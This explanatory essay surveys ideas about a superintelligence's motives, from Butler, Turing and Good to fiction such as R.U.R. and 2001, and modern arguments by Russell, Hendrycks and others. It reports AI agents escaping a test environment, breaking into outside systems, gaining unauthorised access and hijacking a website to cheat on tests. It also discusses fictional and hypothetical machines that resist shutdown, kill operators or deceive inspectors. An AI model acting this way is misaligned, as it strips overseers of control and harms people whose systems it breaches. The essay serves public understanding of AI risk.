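# What a superintelligence would want from people, and why the prospect frightens them

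## What people mean when they ask what a superintelligence would want

A superintelligence is a machine that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has shown that one exists, and researchers have no agreed test for recognizing one. Even so, people have argued for more than 150 years about what such machines would want. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) traces the argument to the 1860s, when the English author Samuel Butler applied Darwin's new theory to machines in a New Zealand newspaper. Since then, writers have expected the machines to rebel, rule, ignore people, baffle them or look after them. For most of that time, the debate took place mostly among novelists, philosophers and a few mathematicians. In 2026 it reached the front pages because some of the engineers who build the strongest systems said publicly that they were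 afraid.

### The terms

A chess program on a phone can beat a world champion but can do nothing else. A superintelligence would surpass the best people in nearly every field, from chemistry to contract law to salesmanship, as that program does in chess. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* distinguishes superintelligence from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence has to meet a higher standard because it is compared with the most capable people in each field.

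The word is now also used more loosely. President Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence in general, as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* notes with some irritation, and the podcast host Shapira, in *“Superintelligence.com” Founder's Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%*, lists a White House order titled "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". A headline from late 2026 that contains the word may therefore be about an ordinary chatbot.

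A motive is what a system is trying to bring about, not what it does on one occasion or what it says it wants. A nephew who brings his aunt flowers every Sunday may want her company or her house, and he would bring the same flowers either way. Saying that a system has a motive doesn't imply that it has feelings. A chess program is trying to win in the sense that its moves, taken together, make sense only as steps towards winning.

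Opacity is the difficulty of knowing a machine's motives. The machine may be too strange for us to understand, its mechanism may be too complicated to follow, or it may hide what it wants.

Anthropomorphism means attributing human mental traits to something that is not human, as when an office worker calls the printer spiteful because it jams before a deadline. Projection is narrower, and means attributing one's own motives, or those of one's society, to another being, as when a man who reads his wife's letters suspects her of reading his. Someone who calls the sea angry is anthropomorphising it, but he is projecting only if the anger is his own.

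### Three questions in one

People who ask what a superintelligence would want are often asking three questions that have to be answered separately: what it would try to do, whether anyone could find that out, and why the prospect is frightening.

Kornetzke (2026), in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence*, gives a good example of how they get mixed up. He shares the general worry, but he objects that discussion jumps from a machine "vastly more intelligent than us" to a machine that exterminates us, as though the steps between were obvious. Even if the machine is autonomous, has goals that conflict with human ones, and regards people as a threat because they could switch it off, he argues that it need not kill them. It could negotiate, deter, make itself indispensable, or leave for the asteroids, where there is more matter and energy than on Earth. The objection is sound as far as it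 goes, since having a goal does not determine how the machine would pursue it. But his alternatives also include manipulating people and becoming impossible to control, and most of those who fear a superintelligence would count either as a disaster.

Whether people could know a superintelligence's motives depends on the evidence and methods available to them. Even if it meant no harm, its makers might have no way to check, and a careful engineer would then have to treat it much as she would a dangerous one.

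Psychologists and historians can study people's fear of a superintelligence without settling anything about machines. Someone bitten by a dog in childhood may fear every dog in the street, and the dog next door may still bite. Explaining where a fear came from is different from showing that it is mistaken, though writers on both sides of this subject confuse the two.

### How the idea grew

One of the most quoted early sentences on the subject comes from *John von Neumann*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend, who was one of the founders of computing. Ulam recalled a conversation between them about the ever faster progress of technology. Without mentioning machines or intelligence, he wrote that this progress seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on as before. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function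 stops behaving in the ordinary way, as 1/x does at zero.

Von Neumann came closer to the later idea in his work on automata. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, by the blogger lukeprog (2012), quotes this work in a timeline of early arguments. In 1948 and 1949, von Neumann argued that an automaton below a certain level of complexity can build only automata simpler than itself. Above that level, it can build more complex ones, which build still more complex ones, and the process "can become explosive". He was describing complexity in general, but Alan Turing wrote specifically about thinking machines in 1951, saying that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

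I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime code-breaking, turned the idea into an argument. His 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Since designing machines is intellectual work, such a machine could design a better machine than any person could, and that machine could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make. The argument also assumes that each improvement leaves the next one about as easy to find. If every step is much harder than the last, the improvements may peter out.

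Good's paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. But he attached a condition to his conclusion, that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. This condition concerns the machine's motives, which his other writings also discuss. According to lukeprog's timeline, he thought in 1959 that the outcome could be Utopia or extermination and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". In 1970 he responded to the suggestion that people could simply switch off the power. He answered that the machine might recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and pick older men who had no fear of losing their jobs, and that it could later replace them with robots. People should therefore keep an eye on the machines' "motivation", he wrote, as they should with politicians. He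 hoped that an association would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980.

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, combined Ulam's word, "singularity", with Good's mechanism, in which intelligent machines design better ones. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, told a NASA-sponsored symposium that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He said it might come from computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, close links between a person and a machine, or improvements to the biological brain. Vinge thought Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would not be anyone's tool.

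Vinge also distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind that differs in kind. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at enormous speed for a thousand years, would produce even one human insight. Most speculation, he thought, pictured only the weak form. People could perhaps guess at the aims of a mind like their own that merely thinks faster, but they have much less basis for guessing at the aims of a different kind of mind. Five years later Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), including Vinge, debated the question on an email list in a thread headed "Are posthumans understandable?"

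The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to popularize the word "superintelligence" with his 2014 book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. In a 2012 paper on what such a machine would aim at, he made two claims whose names are now in common use. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Instrumental convergence holds that very different goals give an agent the same intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. If both are true, a machine could be dangerous without hating anyone. Bostrom has since grown more hopeful, and he told New Humanist that superintelligence is "the big unlock" on the way to any really great future.

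### How things stand in late 2026

The most striking evidence of what current AI systems can do came from mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, had gone unproved for more than 160 years. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. He released it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check an argument step by step. The proof fills 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, according to Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran four machine checks, one of them with an independently written checker, and none reported an error. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the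 proof of the classical hypothesis on 21 November. Two days later, Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, still described the work as unchecked.

The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that nobody yet fully understands the proof, and Alpöge has said that Claude often "outpaced" him. Rubinstein's 265-page working guide for human readers still rests the central inequality on thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. So people can be confident that the result is right without being able to say why it is true. This is a mild case of opacity because Lean can check a proof, but no comparable tool exists for checking a motive.

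One major success in mathematics does not make an AI system a superintelligence. Outlook India, drawing on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, notes that general-purpose systems still make basic errors in multi-step projects and produce false information, and that no AI system has yet developed its own successor without people.

The fear had filled the news two months before the proof, more because of how AI systems behaved than how clever they were. In July, agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) built on OpenAI's models escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In early September, according to LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026), Reuters revealed that a swarm of OpenAI agents had earlier hijacked a communally edited German website and used it to cheat in tests. Anthropic also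 disclosed incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

Days after the Reuters story, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is out. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* puts the post's audience at more than 125 million views and reports that he left before his shares vested, which makes it harder to read the warning as an advertisement for the company. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of making a system's aims match its makers' intentions), replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at above 10 per cent, a personal judgement with no past cases to base it on. He also conceded that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning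 a superintelligence. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that both men also said current models pose no threat of extinction, a qualification that spread less widely than the warning.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for outside evaluators inside the laboratories and for coordination on how fast to proceed, first among companies and then among countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the call. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) suspect all three of self-interest but warn that dismissing the danger for that reason could be catastrophic.

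The computer scientist Cal Newport rejected the premise in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), writing that "we have no idea how to create such machines." He regards self-improving AI as a trope that futurists have recycled since Good's paper, and thinks that enlarging today's language models will not be nearly enough to create a superintelligence. The Riemann proof, which came ten weeks later, is evidence against the view that such models can only rearrange what people already know. It doesn't refute Newport's main claim, which is about a machine that surpasses people at nearly everything.

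In November, Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board who was speaking for himself, gave a series of public lectures on the risk from AI. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, declared that "superintelligence is arriving", and members of Congress renewed their calls for a pause or a ban. Wang found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a machine a thousand times more capable than themselves in every field. As quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he argued that people would lose control because the machine would be so capable, but did not discuss what it would be trying to do with that control.

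### The answers on offer

Writers have filled that gap with five main pictures of the machine's motive. Two further arguments concern the people who are afraid.

| View | What its supporters claim | A familiar likeness |
|---|---|---|
| Revenge or freedom | The machine would resent its servitude, and want to end it or repay it | A servant who turns on the household |
| Supremacy | It would take the ruling place that people now hold | A newly arrived species that takes over an island |
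| No motive toward people | It would pursue some other goal, and people would be an obstacle or a resource | A road crew that digs up an anthill |
| Unknowable | Its aims would lie beyond human understanding, or beyond human power to verify | A cat watching its owner fill in a tax return |
| Our good | It would look after people, perhaps more thoroughly than they would like | A nurse who never lets the patient out of bed |
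| The fear confuses two things | Intelligence brings no wish to dominate; people assume the link because they know it from themselves | Neighbours who suspect the cleverest child in school of plotting to run the town |
| The fear is a self-portrait | People expect from the machine what their own society does to the weak | An empire that sees an invader in every passing ship |

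## The servant that turns on its maker

The belief that a machine would want revenge or freedom is older than the computer. In Ambrose Bierce's story "Moxon's Master", dated to 1893 in Aberystwyth University's guide to technology in literature, a chess-playing automaton strangles the inventor who has just beaten it. Such stories are poor evidence of what a real machine would do, because an author can give a machine any motive that makes a good scene. But they have shaped what people expect, and their machines have more varied motives than the phrase "robot uprising" suggests.

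### Four machines and their reasons

The Czech writer Karel Čapek's play gave robots their name, from *robota*, a word for forced labour. According to Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, he wrote it in 1920 and it opened in Prague early the next year. In the English stage version, Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923), the robots are workers of artificial flesh that a factory sells for 150 dollars each. Their designer left out everything that did not help them work. They are highly intelligent but have no wishes and no fear of death. Sulla, a robot typist who knows four languages, calmly agrees that she would let the managers cut her open.

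The trouble begins when Helena, who came to the island to liberate the robots and married the general manager, persuades the factory's physiologist, Dr Gall, to make them more human. She hopes they will then understand people and not hate them. Gall alters what he calls the "irritability" of a few hundred robots. One of these, Radius, smashes the statues in the drawing room and refuses to work. He tells Helena that people are weaker and less skilful than robots and "only give orders". He says he doesn't want a master, then that he wants "to be master over people".

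The robots' manifesto calls man a parasite and orders the robots to kill every human being and then go back to work. They spare one man, a builder, because he works with his hands. Their grievance is that of workers against an idle class. When the builder later asks why they destroyed everyone else, Radius answers that slaughter and domination are necessary "if you would be human beings". He advises the builder to read history, as he himself had done when Helena put him in charge of the library.

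Radius's reasons are therefore human ones, as Čapek intended. According to Seton Hill University, Čapek told critics in London that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots". The translator toned down the ending and merged two robot characters into one, so some of what Radius says in English may belong to a different robot in Czech.

AM, the computer in Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), has killed nearly everyone on Earth and keeps a few people alive to torture them. LitCharts' *humanity vs technology* quotes the narrator's explanation that people unintentionally made AM sentient, but it could do nothing with its thoughts: "AM could not wander, AM could not wonder, AM could not belong." In a speech quoted in Scientific American's *Neuroscience in Fiction*, AM says that if the word "hate" were engraved on every nanoangstrom of its 387 million miles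 of circuits, all those engravings would not equal a billionth of the hate it feels for humans.

AM wants revenge for having been made, but gets nothing from it, since it is "still trapped" after the killing. Its motive is easy to understand, like that of a prisoner who blames his jailers. The weak point is the narrator's remark that machines have always had an "innate loathing" for the soft creatures who built them. Captivity could explain why AM is miserable, but not why it blames people for an accident, and Ellison fills that gap by assuming that machines hate people to begin with.

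HAL, the ship's computer in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), turns on its crew for a different reason. *Life, but not as we know it* (Goode, 2018) describes HAL as changing from a benign assistant "into a murderous psychopath", which conveys the effect on the audience but leaves out the cause. HAL reports a fault in an antenna unit that turns out to be sound. The two astronauts on duty go where it can't hear them and discuss disconnecting it, but HAL reads their lips. It then kills one of them and the three crew members in hibernation, and tells the survivor that the mission is too important for him to jeopardize. Arthur C. Clarke's novel, written alongside the film, gives an earlier cause. HAL's makers had built it to give accurate information, but its superiors then ordered it to hide the purpose of the voyage from the crew, and the strain of doing both produces its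 errors.

HAL wants to finish the mission and stay switched on. It says it is afraid as the surviving astronaut pulls out its memory, but the plot would work without this human touch. Any system with a mission to complete would have a reason to stop a crew that was about to disconnect it.

Skynet, the American defence computer in *The Terminator* (1984), has even less inner life. Baker (2024), in *Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI*, writes that it becomes self-aware, perceives humans as a threat and makes war on them. In the film, a soldier from the future says it came to see all people as the enemy, including its own side, and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them. The 1991 sequel adds that its operators had tried to shut it down. Skynet wants to survive, as any animal does, but its reasoning that striking first is safest is human, and film audiences in the last decade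 of the Cold War would have recognized it.

According to Goode, R.U.R., *2001*, the Terminator films and *The Matrix* share one plot, in which a machine becomes conscious, rebels and turns into something its makers didn't intend. That fits Radius and Skynet well enough but fits HAL badly, because in Clarke's version HAL goes wrong by trying to obey all its orders at once. Of the four machines, only AM, Ellison's computer, wants revenge in the strict sense. Radius wants to rule, and Skynet and HAL want to avoid being switched off. The objection that revenge is a silly motive for a machine is therefore a good one against AM but hardly applies to HAL.

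### Asimov's reply

Robots kept turning against their creators throughout the fiction of the 1920s and 1930s. Some stories had kindly machines, and Stanisław Lem later wrote about minds whose aims people cannot understand, but the rebel became the stock figure. Isaac Asimov, who began publishing robot stories around 1940, was tired of it. In a passage that Aberystwyth University quotes, he complained that there was "only one basic plot to the intelligent-machine story", in which people create a machine to serve them and it ends up dominating them.

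Asimov called the attitude behind the plot the "Frankenstein complex", after the scientist in Mary Shelley's novel whose creature turns on him. It is the fear that whatever people make in their own likeness will escape them and harm them, however carefully they build it. He thought a different worry lay underneath, and wrote that the great fear was that machinery would supplant people, not that it would harm them.

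Asimov replied as an engineer would, with the Three Laws of Robotics, which he set out in the story "Runaround" (1942). A robot must not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the first two laws. Asimov's robots have these rules built into their brains at the factory, much as a knife comes with a handle. The laws would have stopped all four machines. The first forbids the killing, the second forbids Radius to refuse work, and the third ranks a machine's survival below human life, whereas Skynet put its own survival first.

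Many of his plots, however, are about the laws producing results nobody wanted. In "Runaround", a robot sent to fetch selenium from a pool on Mercury ends up running in circles around it. The order was casual, the pool is dangerous, and the designers had strengthened this model's rule of self-protection because it was expensive, so at a certain distance that rule exactly balances the rule of obedience. Kanta Dihal, a scholar of literature and science, calls the laws "a storytelling device" in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*. She also finds it "slightly terrifying" that a 100-page US Navy report referred to them.

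Asimov also conceded more to the old plot than his complaint suggests. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), his robot psychologist, Susan Calvin, says that all normal life resents domination, especially by an inferior, and that only the First Law keeps a robot submissive. On her account, the laws suppress this resentment without removing it, so the robot still resents people as Radius does.

### Four hopes and four fears

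Dihal and the philosopher Stephen Cave looked at the subject more broadly in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019). They surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorted the main hopes and fears they found into four pairs. The illustrations in the last column are invented.

| Hope | Fear paired with it | What the change might look like |
|---|---|---|
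| Immortality: a much longer life | Inhumanity: losing one's identity | A patient replaces one failing part after another and is no longer sure who has survived |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant | A bookkeeper who hated the ledgers finds that nobody needs her |
| Gratification: machines that fulfil one's desires | Alienation: people becoming redundant to each other | A widower prefers a companion that never contradicts him to his own children |
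| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: machines turning against people | A general's robot army stops taking his orders |

According to Cave and Dihal, control links the hope and the fear in each pair. The same machine inspires hope in people who expect to stay in charge of it and fear in people who don't. A survey like this can show which ideas recur and how they go together, but not that any of them is likely. Cave and Dihal warn that the picture people have of AI may be "quite detached from the reality of the technology", but argue that the picture still matters because it can influence how people develop, use and regulate AI.

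Dominance and uprising belong together because both require a machine stronger than the people it faces. A ruler who wants an army that no rival can resist wants one that he couldn't resist either. If it stops obeying him, he is as defenseless against it as his enemies were. In Čapek's play, American workers revolt and smash the robots that have replaced them, people give the robots firearms to use against the rebels, and governments then turn the robots into soldiers. By the time of the uprising, robots outnumber people by at least a thousand to one, and they can shoot. Even then, the general manager plans new factories that will make a different robot for every nation, so that the robots will hate one another and people will be safe.

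A story about an uprising needs a reason for the machine to stop doing what its owner wants. In the other pairs, the machine doesn't have to want anything of its own. It can make the bookkeeper redundant by doing exactly what its owner asked, and the companion can empty the widower's life by being as agreeable as its makers intended.

### Whether a useful machine must be able to refuse

The best argument behind these stories comes from Dihal's lecture for Cambridge's Institute of Continuing Education. Dihal argues that people's hopes for intelligent machines require them to imagine machines with humanlike qualities, and that the qualities a machine would need to fulfil those hopes would also give it the autonomy to choose not to. A shipowner faces the same problem. If the sea were always calm, he could lock the rudder and send the ship off without a crew. Because it isn't, he hires a captain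 who can judge when to leave the planned course, and that captain could also decide to sail to another port.

A chess program seems to be a counterexample to Dihal's argument. It chooses its own moves, many of which its programmers would never have found, yet it cannot decline to play. Freedom to choose the means does not have to bring freedom to reject the end. The argument is stronger when the task is vague. An instruction to win at chess needs no interpretation, but a machine that looks after someone's elderly father has to decide what looking after him involves, including whether to bring him a fourth whisky when he orders it. If it can make that decision, it can refuse an order. The argument therefore holds for broad, loosely worded tasks, which are the ones people most hope to hand to a superintelligence. It shows that such a machine could refuse, but whether it would do so depends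 on what it was trying to do.

Resentment takes more than this. In normal operation an Airbus's flight computers will not carry out a pilot's command that would stall the aircraft, but nobody thinks they resent the pilot. P. F. Strawson's 1962 lecture "Freedom and Resentment" treats resentment as a reaction to other people's ill will or indifference towards oneself. On that account, a machine could resent its work only if it had interests that the work could injure and believed that its makers had disregarded them. It could do the work well without such interests or that belief. In Čapek's play, when Helena proposes paying the robots wages, one of the managers asks what they would buy, since nothing pleases them. He is being callous, but he has a point, because a robot that wants nothing has no reason to resent its work.

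Čapek's plot also separates ability from hatred. Ordinary robots keep accounts, write letters in several languages and fight wars without objecting, and the hatred comes with Gall's alteration. The separation isn't complete, because even before Gall changed anything, a robot would now and then throw down whatever it was holding and gnash its teeth. The managers called this "Robot's Cramp" and sent the robot to be crushed as defective, but Helena suspected a revolt.

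A better defence of Dihal's argument is that makers might add the missing ingredients for practical reasons. Gall is already working on pain nerves when Helena first arrives, because robots that feel nothing break their fingers in the machinery. He admits that pain won't make them happier, but it will protect the stock. A machine that guards itself against damage is worth more than one that doesn't, so makers who want a useful machine could, step by step, build one with something like an interest in its own welfare. It is an open question whether damage would ever hurt it, though Scientific American notes that many neuroscientists don't think consciousness has to be unique to biological tissue.

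Dihal's *Enslaved Minds*, a book chapter, compares robot uprisings with historical slave revolts and suggests that if a machine could suffer from its work, its resentment might also be fair. She argues that giving a machine mental faculties raises ethical questions that giving it muscle power does not, and that an intelligent machine that tried to break free might be as justified as the slaves who did.

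Resentment can be dangerous even when it isn't widespread. When Gall confesses that he altered the robots, the factory's business manager, Busman, calculates that only one in a million was changed and says the alteration doesn't matter. He blames the number of robots the company sold. Both men can be right. A few hundred resentful robots could write the manifesto, and millions of others could carry it out without sharing the grievance, because the factory had built them to follow orders.

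## The successor that treats people as people treat animals

Machines could also push people aside without bearing them a grudge. Samuel Butler imagined this in *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to his local newspaper, The Press. He was then a 27-year-old sheep farmer in New Zealand and signed the letter "Cellarius". The machines he described were kindly, but he still wanted people to destroy every one of them.

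### Butler's horses and dogs

Butler was writing less than four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. He proposed, half in fun, that machines were a new kingdom of life, which had followed the animals as the animals had followed the plants. In his account, all machines descended from the lever. He traced the pocket watch to the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and suggested that watches might one day drive clocks to extinction.

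In Darwin's theory, the struggle to survive and breed decides which varieties last. Among machines, Butler wrote, "subservience to the use of man" decides this. A mill owner orders more of the engines that serve him well and sells the others for scrap. Butler expected this selection to turn machines from servants into masters, because the most useful engine is the one that needs the least attention. People therefore keep adding what he called "self-regulating, self-acting power". The governor on a steam engine, for example, closes the valve when the engine runs too fast, so nobody has to stand beside it. Butler thought this power would one day be to machines what intellect has been to people, and that "we shall find ourselves the inferior race".

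Butler's future machines feel no jealousy, greed or ambition, and people are to them "what the horse and the dog are to man". He thought people would probably be better off tame than wild. The machines would have good reason to be kind, since they would need people to build, feed and repair them. Pessimists Archive's *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)* says he foresaw "hostile creatures", which is nearly the opposite of what he described.

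Even so, Butler ended by calling for "war to the death" against every machine. He added that if people said they could no longer live without machines, that would prove their servitude had already begun. He had not portrayed the machines as cruel, so he must have been objecting to the servitude itself.

In the revised preface to *Erewhon*, Butler described the letter as the first part of the novel that he wrote. In the book, published in 1872, a traveller reaches a country that has banned most machinery and translates the treatise that led to the ban. The treatise writer admits that the machines of his day are harmless and fears only how fast they are changing. He argues that machines "serve that they may rule" and could gain power over people without a fight. Anyone who neglects them or uses inferior ones falls behind his competitors, so everyone has to help them improve.

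He then turns to those of his countrymen who would accept this. They argue that the machines will rule "with a rod of iron, but they will not eat us", that slaves with good masters are tolerably happy, and that the change will be too gradual for anyone to notice. The treatise writer hardly disputes any of it. He calls it "so dishonourable a future", and says he shrinks from it as he would from learning that his remote ancestors were not human. The comparison is odd for a book published in 1872, a year after Darwin's *The Descent of Man*, when many of Butler's readers were getting used to the idea of non-human ancestors. Someone who can accept having apes for ancestors may also be able to accept being surpassed by machines. The treatise writer could answer that machines, unlike ancestors, could rule over us.

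The treatise writer asks his country to destroy the inventions of the last three hundred years. The country settles on 271 years, after a long argument about whether to spare a mangle that washerwomen liked, and a civil war kills about half the population. A rival writer had replied that machines are only extra limbs. He argued that a spade lengthens the forearm and a train is a foot that five hundred people can own together. He is right about spades, but the treatise writer was worried about machines that would have aims of their own, which limbs don't have.

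### Turing's pigs and rats

According to his mother, Turing read *Erewhon* in his teens. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a BBC radio talk, Turing (1951) took up its theme and asked where people would be if machines came to think better than they do. Even if people could keep the machines subservient, perhaps by turning off the power at the right moments, he said, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". He said the pig or the rat might also supersede people, but nobody worried about it because those animals had not become much cleverer. He thought the danger from machines was closer, "remote but not astronomically remote", and would almost certainly come within a thousand years if it came at all.

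Turing (1951) presented *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* on *The '51 Society*, a BBC discussion programme made in Manchester. He said that the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He thought they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*.

Scholars disagree about whether Turing meant his predictions seriously. *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) collects their readings. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, dismissed the predictions in 2004 as "comic-strip stuff". The philosopher Diane Proudfoot called them "gentle mockery", though with a "serious edge". *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence*, from Oxford University Press, makes the fullest case that he was joking. British newspapers of the late 1940s were predicting that thinking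 machines would reduce people to "degenerate serfs", while other commentators promised marvels. On this reading, Turing was making fun of both camps and signaled this by mentioning Butler's satire.

That case relies on some loose quotation. The Oxford post quotes Turing calling the prospect "remote" but omits "but not astronomically remote". It also combines two talks, so that his mention of *Erewhon* in one makes his mention of the pig and the rat in the other seem like a joke.

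Gonçalves argues that Turing was being ironic, and that his target was intellectuals who feared being replaced by machines. In 1947 Turing told the London Mathematical Society that the "masters" who programmed computers might resist being replaced, and might protect their jobs with "well chosen gibberish". In 1948 he wrote that intellectual people disliked the idea of a mechanical rival as much as anyone, and had more to lose. Gonçalves finds the same argument in Turing's work every year until 1951, so it was probably not a passing joke. Gonçalves also claims that Turing hoped the machines would spread power more evenly, but this is harder to establish because Turing never said so directly.

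Turing was most likely serious about the possibility and amused by the fear. People who give a warning usually want their listeners to act, and Butler at least pretended to want this in his letter. Turing asked for no precautions in these passages, and he continued to argue that people should try to build the machines.

### Gorillas, chickens and natural selection

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the modern version of this fear its usual name, the gorilla problem. The ancestors of today's gorillas also gave rise, by accident, to the human line, and gorillas now have only the future that people allow them. Russell asks whether people could keep their "supremacy and autonomy" alongside machines much more intelligent than they are. Most people wish gorillas no harm, but clearing a forest for farmland still takes away their home. Russell also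 discusses Butler's novel, and doubts that a ban on AI would hold when the technology is worth so much money.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, says in an interview transcribed in Metacast's *Godfather of AI* that anyone who wants to know what life is like "when you're not the apex intelligence" should "ask a chicken". Farmers kill more than 70 billion chickens a year, most of them weeks old. *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that a year after that interview, Hinton was still saying that people are creating beings who will soon be much smarter than they are.

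The gorilla and the chicken show what it is like to be the weaker species. They don't explain why a machine that people built to be useful would end up in the stronger position. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, tried to supply the explanation in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). His argument begins with a standard point in biology, that natural selection does not require genes or even living things. It requires only three conditions, and he expects AI systems to meet all of them:

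1. **Variation.** Many companies and governments will build AI agents, and the agents will differ.
2. **Inheritance.** New agents will resemble earlier ones, because developers copy, adapt and imitate what already exists.
3. **Unequal success.** Some kinds of agent will spread more than others, because they are cheaper, faster or more persuasive.

If these conditions hold, the traits that help an agent spread will become more common, whether or not anyone wanted them. Hendrycks then asks which traits those would be. Two delivery companies might use similar AI agents to plan routes and set prices. One has a manager check every decision, while the other lets its agent act alone and undercuts the first. The cautious company must either dismiss its manager or lose its customers. Armies would face the same pressure, with more at stake. Agents that take over human jobs, deceive inspectors or acquire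 resources could spread in this way.

Hendrycks also argues that selection tends to favour selfishness. He uses the word as biologists do when they call a cuckoo chick selfish for pushing its host's eggs out of the nest, whatever the chick feels. Animals cooperate mostly with relatives or with partners who can return the favour. AI agents would not be related to people, and would gain little from cooperating once people had little to offer them. He concludes that if the agents were also more intelligent than people, people could lose control of their future.

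Butler made the competitive part of this argument in 1872, when his treatise writer complained that machines "have got man to do their struggling for them". The biological part is more open to question. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024). They accept that AI systems vary, inherit traits and compete, but argue that the process looks more like domestication than evolution in the wild. Developers can select agents for docility, as breeders did with dogs. Even in a ruthless market, selfish agents would not necessarily win, because customers may prefer obedient ones.

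But breeders can control only the animals they keep. In the 1950s the geneticist Warwick Kerr brought African honeybees to Brazil, hoping to breed a bee that would make more honey in the tropics. In 1957, 26 swarms escaped and bred with local bees, and their aggressive descendants had reached Texas by 1990. Boudry and Friederich make the same exception for AI systems that copy themselves without supervision, which they agree with Hendrycks could be a grave danger. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether people would keep control of the copying.

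### Testing the comparison

Russell's gorillas and Hinton's chickens share an argument, which runs as follows:

1. People have power over other animals because they are more intelligent.
2. A superintelligence would be far more intelligent than people.
3. It would therefore have a similar power over people.
4. People use their power over animals for their own purposes, often at the animals' expense.
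5. A superintelligence would therefore do the same to people.

The second premise is true by definition, if anyone builds such a machine. The others need more support.

Intelligence alone did not give people power over gorillas. People with brains much like ours have existed for around 300,000 years, and for nearly all that time a man with a spear had good reason to avoid a silverback. Guns and chainsaws changed that, and no one person could have invented either from scratch. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people owe their dominance mostly to knowledge that builds up over generations. One of his examples is the explorers Burke and Wills, who died in 1861 in a part of the Australian interior where Aboriginal people lived well. The explorers were no less intelligent than the local people, but they didn't know how to prepare the local food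 safely.

An experiment by Herrmann and colleagues (2007) supports him. They gave similar puzzles to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-year-old children. The children did no better than the chimpanzees at problems about space, quantity and cause, but did much better at learning from others. Butler's treatise writer had the same thought when he guessed that people without tools, or the knowledge to make them, would be extinct in six weeks.

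This weakens the comparison for a single machine in a locked room, which might be brilliant yet as helpless as a lost explorer. It weakens the comparison much less for machines that can learn from one another and from everything people have written down. Turing predicted such learning in 1951, when he described machines that would never die and would sharpen their wits in conversation.

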